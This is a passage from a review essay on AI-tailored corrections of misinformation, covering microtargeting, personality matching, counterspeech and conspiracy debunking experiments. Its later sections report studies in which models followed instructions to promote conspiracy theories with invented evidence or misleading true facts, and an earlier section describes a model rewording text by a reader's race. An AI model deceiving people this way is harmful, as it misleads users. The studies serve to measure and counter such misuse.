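Accuracy is also a weak measure of belief here, because the pop-up stated the correct answer and a reader could score 100% by repeating it without being convinced. In the earlier phase, a label with no explanation raised accuracy from 55.0% to 79.3%.

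A master's student checked GPT-4's explanations for all 373 headlines and found faulty reasoning in 24% of them, even though the researchers had given the model the correct verdict each time. Readers still rated the generic GPT-4 explanations helpful or very helpful 92% of the time. The error rate comes from a 2023 model and is weak evidence about current ones. The mismatch between quality and ratings is a more lasting problem, because readers may approve of a personalised correction whose argument is wrong.

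### What the model assumes about people

Gabriel and colleagues also tested how changing one characteristic of an imaginary reader affected the wording. They started with a conservative, white, uneducated man aged 30 to 49. Higher numbers in the table mean text that is easier to read or more formal.

| Reader described to GPT-4 | Ease of reading | Formality |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative, white, uneducated man, 30–49 | 56.0 | 78.0 |
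| Same, but liberal | 56.0 | 77.8 |
| Same, but Black | 59.3 | 71.4 |
| Same, but educated | 38.4 | 96.5 |
| Same, but a woman | 51.6 | 87.8 |
| Same, but 65 or older | 55.0 | 81.7 |
| No description | 40.7 | 92.6 |

Changing the reader's race from white to Black made the text simpler and less formal, even though education, age and politics stayed the same. The only basis for that change is an assumption about how Black people talk or what they can understand. Gabriel and colleagues do not think the difference was harmful in itself in this setting, but they see it as a sign of potentially discriminatory assumptions in the model. A health agency using such a system would word its advice differently depending on people's race, and a reader who compared messages with a colleague might reasonably be insulted.

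Changing the reader's politics, by contrast, barely changed the style. The liberal and conservative versions may still have used different arguments, which these measures would not detect. But race, gender and education affected the wording much more than politics did, which is odd if party loyalty is the reason for tailoring.

Readers may have liked the personalised versions partly because they were written in plainer English. The bottom row shows that without a description of the reader, GPT-4 wrote almost as formally and densely as it did for an educated reader. A fact-checker could offer everyone plainer English without guessing who they are.

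### Citing the right newspapers

A correction can also be tailored to a group by citing sources its members prefer. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, the experiment with 1,265 participants around the 2024 election, a chatbot tried to cite news outlets that each person preferred. A separate program used people's demographic and personality answers to predict which outlets they favoured among ten, ranging from MSNBC on the left to Fox News on the right. It also predicted whether they would respond best to a style that emphasised credible sources, empathy or evidence. GPT-4o mini then summarised relevant articles and rewrote the summary in that style, using at most four sentences.

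Participants rated statements about immigration, inflation, fuel and overpopulation, then saw three replies from other people, or two from people and one from the chatbot. The resulting shift towards the truth did not differ significantly by party. The study had no untailored chatbot for comparison, so the shift may have come from adding an accurate, sourced reply to a discussion between strangers rather than from the tailoring.

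Matching outlets to people's politics may not be the best approach. People moved further towards the truth when the chatbot cited outlets with different political leanings than when all its sources leaned the same way. The researchers suggest that agreement across party lines makes it harder to dismiss a fact as partisan. This finding is tentative because the mix of sources was not random and only 241 rounds had mixed sources, compared with 962 in which the sources shared a leaning. If it holds up, a fact-checker could cite both Fox News and the New York Times to everyone instead of predicting which outlet would suit each person.

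### Microtargeting political opinions

Much larger experiments have tested this kind of tailoring, known as microtargeting, on political opinions. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another on school education with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against participants' existing views. Some people read a generic message, and others read one tailored to the demographic and political information they had given at the start. Further groups had one of two kinds of conversation with the model, and control groups received no persuasion on the issue.

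The messages and conversations generally moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 points, and the microtargeted message did about as well as the generic one. Argyle and colleagues calculate that their experiments could reliably detect differences of more than about 1.5 points. The results therefore rule out the large advantage that many campaigners expect from microtargeting, though a smaller gain is possible.

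An analysis of the messages' text suggests a reason. The researchers used software to map how similar the messages were, and the microtargeted and generic ones formed separate clusters. When they mapped one-sentence summaries of the main arguments instead, the two kinds overlapped heavily. GPT-4 had apparently changed the presentation but kept the main arguments, and presenting the same argument differently seems to persuade people about as well as the original.

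Other results are mixed. Argyle and colleagues note that Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts found little gain from microtargeted messages in a 2024 study, while other researchers have found significant benefits. The best-known favourable result comes from *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, published in final form by Francesco Salvi and colleagues in 2025. In its debates, GPT-4 clearly outperformed human opponents only when it had personal information about the participant. However, this result compares GPT-4 with human debaters, not with GPT-4 lacking that information.

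The most precise estimate comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers personalised some conversations in three ways. The simplest was to give the model the person's initial rating and their explanation of it. They also trained models on conversations that included participants' demographic and political details, and trained a separate model to use those details to pick the most persuasive of several replies.

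Conversations without personalisation moved opinions by 8.5 points, and personalisation added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64). No personalisation method added more than 1 point in any of the experiments. Tailoring made the models slightly more persuasive, but detecting the effect took a very large sample.

Hackenburg and colleagues also varied the model's strategy. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to use moral reframing did significantly worse than the simple instruction. The models may often have had to guess what a person valued, so this result may understate how well moral reframing can work. Still, it suggests that a model that concentrates on values may devote less of the conversation to evidence, which is usually what changes minds.

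### From opinions to facts

In one respect, opinions are easier to change with this kind of tailoring than factual beliefs. Whether a country should admit more immigrants depends partly on what a person cares about, so an appeal to their values can give them a real reason to change their mind. Such an appeal is not evidence about whether fraud changed the 2020 election result, though it can make the evidence easier to accept. If tailoring adds less than half a point where values are relevant, it is unlikely to add much more to a factual correction.

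However, most policy questions are less closely tied to identity than election fraud is. Hackenburg and colleagues covered 707 issues, and few people would feel disloyal for changing their minds about most of them. If framing helps only when a fact threatens someone's group, an average across all those issues could hide the benefit. The experiment by Hopkins and colleagues was smaller, but it matters here because it tested a belief closely tied to party, and adding values still did not help.

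The small effect of personalisation in conversations may also be partly because models without personal information at the start could still adapt. The conversations in the British experiments averaged seven turns, which gave these models time to learn a good deal about the person. The simplest personalisation method used people's own explanations, so the result also applies to tailoring to stated reasons. It makes a large gain from knowing those reasons in advance less likely in a conversation, but it doesn't show how much they would add to a single message, where the model has no chance to find them out. Argyle and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing single messages, though they tailored them to demographic and political details rather than people's reasons.

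If personalisation added the same proportion to a factual correction as it did to political persuasion (0.43 / 8.5, or about 5%), a correction that lowers belief by 13.2 points would gain about 0.7 points. Detecting that with the methods of the second 2026 experiment by Costello and colleagues would require

350 × (4.6 / 0.7)² ≈ 15,100 people per group.

No experiment on corrections has been nearly that large, so such a gain could exist undetected. It would be a weak reason to collect data on people's party, race and religion, particularly if the model then uses those details to stereotype them.

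Framing could still affect whether people read a correction at all, because outside an experiment they choose what to read. A Republican might open an article about honest local vote counters and scroll past one headed "Fact check: Trump's false claims". To test that, researchers would have to offer people corrections with different framings and count how many people choose to read each one.

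## Tailoring to personality, reasoning style and posting history

A correction can also be adapted to how a person thinks or writes. Maureen's numbered list, with a way to check each fact, is based on the assumption that careful, orderly people are more easily persuaded in that format. Research on advertising offers some support for this idea. But in the main experiment on corrections, a vaccine message written for extraverts worked about as well as a good generic one, and a message aimed at people with pseudoscientific beliefs didn't work at all.

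### Matching advertisements to personality

Psychologists often describe personality using five traits, known as the Big Five:

- openness, an interest in new ideas and experiences
- conscientiousness, a tendency to be organised and dependable
- extraversion, a tendency to be outgoing and energetic
- agreeableness, a tendency to be warm and cooperative
- neuroticism, a tendency to worry and become upset

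Personality traits vary by degree, and researchers usually measure them by asking people how much they agree with statements about themselves. The matching hypothesis is that a message is more persuasive when its wording or content suits the reader's traits.

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, tested personalized messages written by early OpenAI models. In one experiment, they asked GPT-3 for an iPhone advertisement for "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone reserved and quiet, and asked 120 people which was more effective. The more extraverted people were, the more they preferred the extraverted version. Matching also worked for openness and conscientiousness but not for agreeableness, perhaps because agreeable people are easier to persuade whatever the message. Across all the experiments,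 including those on politics and health, 20 of 33 tests showed a significant effect in the expected direction.

Most of those tests compared matched messages with mismatched ones, so some of the effect may come from the mismatch, as Matz and colleagues acknowledge. Their last experiment compared personalised advertisements with generic ones. ChatGPT wrote each of 297 people an advertisement based on their most extreme trait, which the researchers knew from earlier surveys. People who first saw a personalised advertisement for a weekend in Rome rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who first saw a generic one, and they were willing to pay $117 more. When each person rated both versions, the differences were 0.24 points and $58. For Nike trainers, personalisation made no significant difference. This may be because a trip to Rome, which can be about nightlife or ancient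 history, offers more to personalise than a pair of shoes.

The result was weaker for health messages. Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT write messages encouraging exercise, tailored either to people who focus on achieving good outcomes or to people who focus on preventing bad ones. People slightly favoured the version that matched their focus, but the difference was not statistically significant (standardised effect 0.12, interval −0.03 to 0.27).

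Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite real political Facebook advertisements for people high or low in openness, and tested each model's versions on about 800 British participants. Participants found ChatGPT's versions more persuasive when they more closely matched their own level of openness, but the effect for GPT-3 narrowly missed significance. Simchon and colleagues describe their effects as rather small. In their simulation, replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match moved about 2.5% of readers past the midpoint of the persuasiveness scale. They measured only how persuasive people found the advertisements, and did not compare the tailored versions with a generic one.

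Later work suggests that matching can fail because the model changes a message's content along with its style. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (Xu, Zhou and Zhao, 2026) tested messages GPT-4 wrote to promote smartwatches and flu vaccination to people high or low in openness or conscientiousness. Among 189 Chinese participants, matching worked only for vaccine messages tailored to conscientiousness, one of the four combinations of topic and trait. The smartwatch message for people low in openness described health data, calls and payments, while the one for people high in openness called the watch "a timepiece of art" and said much less about what it does. When the researchers told the model to mention the same key features in every version, matching effects appeared across several traits and topics.

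Xu and colleagues also found that some versions appealed to people regardless of personality. Participants as a whole strongly preferred the down-to-earth vaccine message written for people low in openness, by 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations. A health agency with that result could send everyone that message without testing their personalities.

### Vaccine corrections for extraverts

Lu (2025) tested the idea on false beliefs in *Generative AI for vaccine misbelief correction*, randomly assigning 1,435 American adults to read one of four messages. Participants rated their agreement with false statements about vaccines before and after reading their message.

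| Message | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to vaccines | Real-world example | Baseline for comparison |
| Generic correction | Real-world example, chosen for its quality | About as effective as the extraversion message |
| Correction aimed at extraverts | AI | Significantly reduced false beliefs, particularly among more extraverted people |
| Correction aimed at people with pseudoscientific beliefs | AI | Ineffective, and in some cases strengthened negative attitudes among those with strong pseudoscientific beliefs |

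Vaccines Today's *Vaccine information* quotes Lu saying that people may be more open to messages that feel personally relevant. The stronger result among extraverts fits that idea. However, Lu reports that the tailored message performed only about as well as the generic correction, and it did not improve people's general attitudes to vaccination. A health agency that already has a good leaflet would gain little by replacing it with this message.

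The experiment can't fully isolate the gain from tailoring, because the AI wrote the tailored corrections but not the generic one.

The pseudoscience message failed even though pseudoscientific beliefs seem more relevant to vaccines than extraversion does. This may be because appealing to a way of thinking can also endorse it. For example, telling someone who trusts only natural remedies that vaccines work with the body's natural defences may reinforce the idea that natural things are safer. Backfire effects have often failed to replicate, though, so this result needs repeating before anyone concludes that such messages do harm. Lu recommends that people review AI-written corrections before using them.

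### Thirty-two versions of a fact-check

Dell'Oglio, Bondielli and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Debunking Effectiveness through LLM-based Personality Adaptation*, tailored corrections to all five traits at once, but tested them on language models instead of people. They worked in four steps:

1. They collected 933 false claims from Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, along with its articles and the short verdict summarising each one.
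2. They divided each Big Five trait into high and low, which gives 2⁵ = 32 personality profiles.
3. They told a model, Qwen3-32B, to rewrite each verdict for each profile by changing its tone, emotional appeal and emphasis, but not its facts.
4. They told three models to play a character with each profile and rate how persuasive the verdicts were, from 1 to 7. Each character rated the version written for it, two versions written for other profiles, and Full Fact's original.

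The model characters generally gave the highest ratings to the version written for their own profile, but they also rated versions written for other profiles well above the original. The table shows t-statistics, which measure how clearly a difference stands out from the variation in the ratings. A value above about 2 is statistically significant.

| Comparison | Llama3 | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
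| Matched above original | 92.9 | 88.1 | 78.7 |
| Mismatched above original | 91.4 | 79.3 | 56.1 |
| Matched above mismatched | 14.5 | 30.0 | 37.2 |

The pattern suggests that most of the advantage came from rewriting the verdict at all, though a t-statistic doesn't measure the size of an effect in points. With Llama3 as the reader, a version written for the wrong personality beat the original almost as clearly as one written for the right personality. Even versions written for a profile that differed from the reader's in two to five traits did better than the original.

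One of the false claims was that Albert Bourla, the head of Pfizer, had said he didn't need the COVID-19 vaccine because he was healthy. Full Fact's 30-word verdict is that this is a misquote, that Bourla didn't want to be vaccinated ahead of more vulnerable people, and that he has since had two doses. A 64-word version for an extraverted, agreeable profile adds that Bourla has "shown full confidence in the vaccine" and ends with a line about doing the right thing for the right reason. The rewriting changed more than tone, because it left out the direct correction that the quotation was wrong.

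Several versions for quite different profiles were also nearly identical. Matz and colleagues had run into a related problem when they gave ChatGPT several traits at once. It wrote a sentence for each trait instead of one message that suited the whole person, so they used only the most extreme trait. Newer models may handle this better, but a list of five traits still offers little basis for tailoring a correction about a misquoted interview.

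### Why model readers can't replace people

Dell'Oglio and colleagues acknowledge that their results need testing on people. Language models used as judges tend to favour text written by AI. The researchers argue that this bias doesn't affect their results because all the personalised versions were AI-written. That is a good argument for comparisons between matched and mismatched versions, but not for comparisons with the originals, which human fact-checkers wrote. The comparisons with the originals produced the largest differences.

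The test is also partly circular. The writing model and the judging model were given the same description of the reader, such as "extraverted" and "agreeable", so the judging model may have given higher ratings to text that sounded like the description. A real extravert might enjoy a lively correction and still believe the false claim, or might want a plain answer about a vaccine.

The judges had no false belief to give up, either. They rated how persuasive a verdict seemed, and such ratings predict belief change only weakly even when people give them. The ratings also depended on the model. Qwen3-8B gave the matched version the top score, alone or tied, 88.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% for Qwen3-32B. In Llama3's ratings, some agreeable characters preferred versions written for someone else.

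Model judges could still catch a rewrite that omits the correction or adds an unsupported claim, but measuring how much tailoring helps requires testing it on people who hold the belief. In the study of pro-environmental behaviour described earlier, simulated readers' responses exaggerated the effect of personalisation. The test would also need to compare the tailored versions with a generic verdict rewritten by the same model at the same length.

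### Predicting belief change is different from tailoring

Several studies find that certain people respond more to corrections, such as those who score high on open-minded thinking. A trait that predicts how much a message affects people is called a moderator. A moderator is a good basis for tailoring only if people with different scores on it do best with different messages, which these findings alone don't show.

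The invented figures below show how many points two corrections lower belief in two possible situations.

| Situation | Correction | More open-minded people | Less open-minded people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same correction is best for everyone | Detailed | 14 | 10 |
| | Short | 12 | 8 |
| The best correction depends on the trait | Detailed | 14 | 8 |
| | Short | 12 | 10 |

When the detailed correction works best for everyone, open-mindedness predicts who will change their mind, but measuring it doesn't help choose a correction. Tailoring can help when the short correction works better for less open-minded people. If the two groups are the same size, giving everyone the same correction lowers belief by an average of 11 points, whichever correction is used, and giving each group the one that works better for it lowers belief by an average of 12.

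That assumes the questionnaire puts everyone in the right group. People in the wrong group would get their worse correction, which lowers belief by an average of 10 points. If a quarter of people were misclassified, the average would be

0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 10 = 11.5 points,

and half the gain would be lost. A model that guesses personality from someone's posts will make mistakes too, so it needs a larger difference between the corrections to be worthwhile.

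Cao, Borah and colleagues (2025) found that need for cognition, or how much people enjoy thinking hard, moderated responses to politicised comments against the HPV vaccine. People who saw the comments were more hesitant about the vaccine, which the researchers linked to negative feelings about the original post. This pattern appeared only among people with a low or medium need for cognition. Corrections from the CDC didn't reduce the hesitancy. The finding helps identify who might need a better correction, but it doesn't show what that correction should say.

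To find out whether people with high and low scores on a trait respond best to different corrections, researchers would have to write at least two corrections and randomly assign people from both groups to each. Lu's experiment comes close to this for extraversion. For reasoning style, the obvious corrections to compare are a detailed and a simple explanation of the same facts.

### Asking before answering

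*Ask or Answer* (Song, Anik and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adapts health corrections to a person's health literacy (their ability to understand and judge health information) and how committed they are to the false belief. These characteristics seem more directly useful than personality. The system doesn't receive either score in advance. At each turn of the conversation, it either asks a question to learn more or gives its correction.

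Questions take up people's time, so the system is designed to ask another only when

expected quality after asking − quality of answering now > 0.01 × number of questions already asked.

After three questions, for instance, a fourth has to improve the expected quality of the correction by more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. This addresses a practical problem for any tailored correction. Some people write only that "vaccines are dangerous", which gives the model little to answer, while others have already explained their worry in detail and shouldn't have to answer a long series of questions.

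Song and colleagues trained and tested the system on users simulated by GPT-4o-mini, with nine profiles that combined three levels of literacy with three levels of commitment. Another model judged the corrections. After subtracting a penalty for asking questions, the system scored 0.71 to 0.73, compared with 0.53 to 0.64 for answering immediately. A simpler system that always asked a fixed number of questions scored 0.68 to 0.72, so most of the improvement came from asking questions at all. Deciding when to stop raised the score slightly more and shortened the conversations from 5 turns to about 3.5.

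The judge model was given each simulated person's literacy and commitment, and rated how well the correction's framing, evidence and advice suited them. A well-tailored correction would score highly even if it changed nobody's mind. Three doctoral students gave overall scores similar to the judge's, which suggests that the model's ratings match what people consider good tailoring, but is not evidence that the tailoring persuades.

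Accuracy also varied among the versions of the system that Song and colleagues built on three small open models. A model judge found factual errors in 8% to 14% of corrections from the system built on Gemma, compared with 1% to 3% for the Gemma version that asked a fixed number of questions. Errors did not increase consistently with the other two models. A small gain in fit would not justify that many extra errors.

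In the only test on intended readers, six people compared a correction from the adaptive system with one from the fixed-question system for 50 posts containing health misinformation, without knowing which was which. They preferred the adaptive system's corrections 79.7% of the time.

Before the comparison, each person rated three false claims from 0 to 10 on how accurate they thought the claim was, how certain they were, and how willing they were to change their mind. The researchers combined these ratings into a commitment score:

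commitment = belief × (certainty + 10 − willingness) / 20.

Someone who rates a claim's accuracy at 8, their certainty at 9 and their willingness to reconsider at 3 would score 8 × 16 / 20 = 6.4. The researchers averaged the scores for the three claims and counted an average of 5 or more as strong commitment.

Only one of the six people reached that level, and that person preferred the simpler system, finding its corrections easier to read, less confrontational and less dependent on official authorities. One person's preference is weak evidence, but the other five were open or only hesitant, so they were not the people who most need correcting.

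### Replies based on a user's posts

Tailoring to posting history requires no questionnaire, because a model can read what someone has already written. The best evidence on this comes from counterspeech, which means replying to hateful or abusive posts to discourage them. Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, collected 128 toxic comments from political communities on Reddit and had an older open model, LLaMA2-13B, write replies in 36 ways.

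The baseline version received only the toxic comment. Other versions also received earlier messages in the conversation, ten of the user's past comments, or a summary of twenty. The researchers further trained some versions on examples of counterspeech or ordinary Reddit conversations. They chose seven versions, including the baseline, for about 4,800 crowdworkers to rate.

Two versions matched or beat the baseline, and four did worse. Both successful versions used the original model and gave it the earlier messages, and one also gave it the user's past comments. When raters saw only the toxic comment and the reply, they judged the version with past comments significantly better suited to the situation and more likely to persuade the comment's author. When other raters also saw the conversation and a summary of the user, only the version without past comments was rated significantly more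 likely to persuade the author. An earlier paper from the project, *Contextualized Counterspeech* (2024), emphasised that tailored replies could outperform generic ones, while the later paper gives more weight to how often they don't.

All four unsuccessful versions had undergone further training, which turned out to be the main problem. One received the same conversation and past comments as a successful version, but 90.6% of its replies made no recognisable attempt to moderate the user's behaviour. They read like ordinary Reddit comments, and 8.6% were toxic themselves. The version without further training had neither problem. These failures are therefore weak evidence about whether knowing someone's history is useful.

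The successes don't show much about tailoring to posting history either. The raters never saw a version that used past comments without the conversation or further training. The version that used both past comments and the conversation wrote replies about a third longer than the baseline's, so raters may have liked the extra explanation. The raters also judged whether a reply would persuade somebody else, which, as Cima and colleagues point out, doesn't show how the comment's author would react.

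The study is also a reason to be cautious about automatic evaluation. The researchers had first ranked the versions using computed measures, such as how much a reply's wording overlapped with the user's past comments. The two versions that people rated best were among the worst in that ranking, so copying someone's vocabulary apparently doesn't make a good reply.

### What happened on X

Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, ran a field experiment with 2,664 users of X (formerly Twitter) who had posted hateful content in the summer of 2024. Some users got one of a few prewritten replies, others got a reply that Llama 3 had written for their post, and a control group got none. Half of the replies of each kind appealed to empathy for the people under attack, and half warned of the consequences of posting hate. Over the next two weeks, the researchers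 tracked whether users deleted the post, how many more hateful posts they wrote, and how toxic their language was.

The prewritten warnings significantly reduced hate speech, but the tailored replies didn't, and some results suggested that the tailored replies made users' behaviour worse. The model had the post but not the user's history, so this is evidence about tailoring to what someone has just written.

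Authorship may explain part of the result, because people wrote the generic replies and a model wrote the tailored ones. Bär and colleagues note that readers may be more likely to recognise tailored messages as AI-written, and may then feel deceived or ignore them. Readers may also find a detailed reply from a stranger intrusive. In the conspiracy experiments, by contrast, people had agreed to a conversation and explained their views, so they expected the model to respond to their reasons.

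Hate speech also differs from false belief. A warning that a hateful post could damage someone's reputation gives them a reason to delete it, even if their opinion of the people they attacked stays the same. But it gives them no evidence about whether NASA faked the moon landings. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) notes that counterspeech can reduce later hate speech, while studies of arguments between political opponents have found no effect or more polarisation. The success of generic warnings therefore doesn't mean that a generic correction would work better than one that answers Maureen's point about the flag.

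It does suggest caution about replying to believers unasked. If Maureen posted about the flag, a bot could read her complaints about Washington and use them in its reply. She might find the reply relevant, or she might wonder why a stranger had been reading her old posts. To test this, researchers would have to compare three groups of believers. One would get a generic reply, another a reply to the post alone, and the third a reply that also used their posting history. The same model would have to write all the replies, and the researchers would have to measure belief as well as posting.

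Replies written by language models would need checking before use. Lisker, Gottschalk and Mihaljević (*Debunking with Dialogue?*, 2025) asked GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral to answer comments promoting conspiracy theories, using strategies from psychological research. The replies were often generic, repetitive or superficial, focused too much on people's fears, and frequently included invented facts, figures or sources. Newer models may do better, but these models often failed to supply sound evidence even when their instructions specified how to approach the reader.

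## The same methods can spread false beliefs

A model that can explain to Maureen why the flag stood out straight could also tell someone with mild doubts about the moon landings that the flag proves a hoax. In the ablation experiments by Costello and colleagues, corrections depended on evidence, but a model can invent evidence, and few people can check it during a conversation. True claims could still have an advantage if the real evidence for them is more plentiful and consistent, though false claims could have one if a model that is free to lie can choose whatever would be most convincing.

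### Arguing for and against the same theory

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, compared how a model promotes and debunks conspiracy theories in four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only those who rated it between 25 and 75 out of 100. A model then argued either that the theory was true ("bunking", as the researchers call it) or that it was false. In both cases, the participant's own description of the theory was the first message. The researchers chose unsure people because committed believers and firm sceptics differ in many other ways, which would make the effects of bunking and debunking hard to compare.

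The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, and the researchers allowed it to make up evidence for either side. Belief rose by 13.6 points on average when the model argued for the theory (95% interval 12.2 to 15.1) and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it (10.1 to 14.1). The 1.5-point difference was not statistically significant (interval from 1.0 points in favour of debunking to 4.0 in favour of promotion), so debunking had no large advantage on average. The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o, and its safeguards made little difference. The model argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to, raising belief by 11.9 points, and debunking lowered belief by 12.9.

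Large shifts in belief were more common after debunking than after promotion, a difference the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points after debunking, compared with 7% after promotion. Promotion more often produced small shifts. It may have persuaded many people that the theory might have some truth to it, while debunking led a smaller number to give it up. The researchers found this pattern by looking through the data afterwards, but it appeared again in the fourth experiment.

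Participants also rated the misleading model's arguments as stronger (4.11 out of 5, against 3.84 for the debunking model), more informative and more collaborative. Trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after conversations with the misleading model and by 0.37 after conversations with the debunking model. Participants had picked theories they found partly credible, so the debunking model had to challenge their views while the misleading model supported them. An organisation that judged its chatbot by user ratings could therefore miss that it was misleading people.

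The false beliefs were easy to reverse, at least immediately. After the first experiment, everyone who had heard the case for a theory read that the AI had probably given them false information. They then talked to a second model, which had the transcript and rebutted each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. In one extreme case from the second experiment, a participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after the model argued for the theory, then fell to 10 after the correction.

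That second conversation was closely tailored, because it corrected the exact claims the person had just read. But participants also learned that the first AI had probably lied, which could lower belief by itself, and the correction came within minutes. Someone misled by a chatbot at home gets no such notice and may hold the belief for months before seeing a correction.

### Requiring the model to tell the truth

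In the third experiment, the researchers added a truth constraint. They no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to "always use accurate and truthful arguments". To check whether it complied, they used one model to pick out the specific factual claims in each conversation and another to search the web and score each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. The table counts claims that scored below 40 as false.

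| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when promoting | Fall in belief when debunking | False claims when promoting | False claims when debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard with truth constraint | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

The constraint removed more than 60% of the standard model's power to promote conspiracy theories, while debunking remained about as effective. Part of the reason is that the model didn't argue for the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it had orders to. It often started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points. In the remaining conversations, the average rise must have been about

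(4.55 + 0.148 × 14.4) / 0.852 ≈ 7.8 points.

Costello and colleagues attribute the drop from 11.9 points to 4.6 largely to the model not following its instructions. By this rough estimate, though, weaker arguments account for slightly more than half of the drop.

Even the constrained model raised belief somewhat, because true statements can mislead. Someone arguing that NASA faked the Moon landings could mention that it apparently erased and reused its original tapes of the Apollo 11 moonwalk, but leave out that broadcast copies survive. The researchers call this paltering. Among conversations in which the model argued for a false belief, the quarter with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second. A fact-checker who checked each sentence separately would miss much of what made these conversations misleading.

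The comparison with the earlier experiments is not randomised, because the researchers recruited each sample separately. Participants in the third experiment were also about 11 years younger on average. The comparison within that experiment is more reliable, and debunking was clearly more effective than promotion there.

An honest fact-checker loses little by adding such an instruction to the system prompt, but it is much less useful against a propagandist, who can leave it out.

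### Refusals, and what people would post

The fourth experiment assigned each of 1,272 people to one of four models that were then among the most advanced. The researchers again allowed the models to invent evidence, so any restraint had to come from how the developers had built them.

| Model told to promote the theory | Conversations in which it did so | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
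| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it was instructed to promote it, and refused in another 15.6%. A capable model can therefore resist this kind of misuse, but the other three models mostly followed the instructions. Those three lowered belief by 17.1 to 25.3 points when instructed to debunk the theory. Making a larger share of false claims did not clearly make a model more persuasive, since Claude's share was about half of Grok's and it moved belief at least as far.

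Participants in this experiment also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would probably share a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would probably share one opposing it rose by 22.2 points. Promoting the theory had much less effect. Claude produced the largest increase in the proportion who would probably share a supportive post, 8.8 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance. After talking to GPT-5.2, people became less willing to share supportive posts.

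Debunking reduced people's willingness to spread a theory even when it didn't lower their belief in it. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are careful about what they share because spreading something false can damage their reputation. If so, debunking might limit how far a theory spreads even where it changes few minds. But the participants didn't publish any posts, and they were unsure of their theories from the start. People who are certain, or whose friends all agree with them, may worry less about being wrong in public.

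### Confidence protects true beliefs more than false ones

Truth may have had no advantage on average partly because the participants were unsure to begin with. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked American students and adults reasoning questions with known answers, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. The participants then discussed five questions with an adviser, usually GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, which argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned.

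When the models disagreed with someone, they won them over 81% of the time if the model's answer was right and 71% if it was wrong. These figures leave out conversations in which the model's earlier record could have given it away. The gap depended on confidence:

| Participant's first answer | Persuaded at 50% confidence | Persuaded at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 82% | 60% |
| Wrong | 83% | 77% |

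Unsure people were about equally easy to persuade toward a right or a wrong answer, much like the participants who were unsure about conspiracy theories. Confidence made people considerably harder to argue out of a right answer, but only a little harder to argue out of a wrong one. That is encouraging for corrections, which aim at people who are confident and wrong. However, the estimates come from an exploratory analysis, and few people care much about their answer to a question about billiard balls.

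The advantage for truth also appeared only in conversation. When the model stated an answer without reasons, right answers did no better than wrong ones. Defending a false position over several messages may expose its weaknesses.

### Whether tailoring helps falsehood more

All the models that promoted or debunked conspiracy theories received the person's own account, so these experiments can't show whether tailoring helps one side more than the other. Tailoring could help promotion more, because a model that is free to lie can invent evidence to suit any suspicion, while an honest one has to find something true that answers it. It could instead help debunking more, because an honest model that knows which mistake someone has made can correct it, and a generic case for a conspiracy theory may already persuade people who are half inclined to believe it.

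To find out, researchers would need four groups, each given either tailored or generic messages arguing either for or against the same theories. They would then compare the gain from tailoring in each direction. Detecting a 2-point difference between those gains would take about 3,700 people per group, or 14,800 in total. That is twice as many per group as detecting a single 2-point gain, because the difference combines the uncertainty in both gains.

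### How accurate the corrections are

A health agency with honest intentions would worry instead about how often its chatbot is wrong. For *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, a professional fact-checker assessed 128 claims and found one misleading and none false. With so few claims, the true rate of false or misleading ones could be as high as about 4%, or higher because the claims came from only 11 conversations. In the 2026 experiments, automated checks rated 4.0% to 4.5% of claims false when the standard GPT-4o was debunking. Each conversation contained about 12 checkable claims, so 4% means roughly one false claim in every two conversations, though the checking model may have wrongly rated some claims as false.

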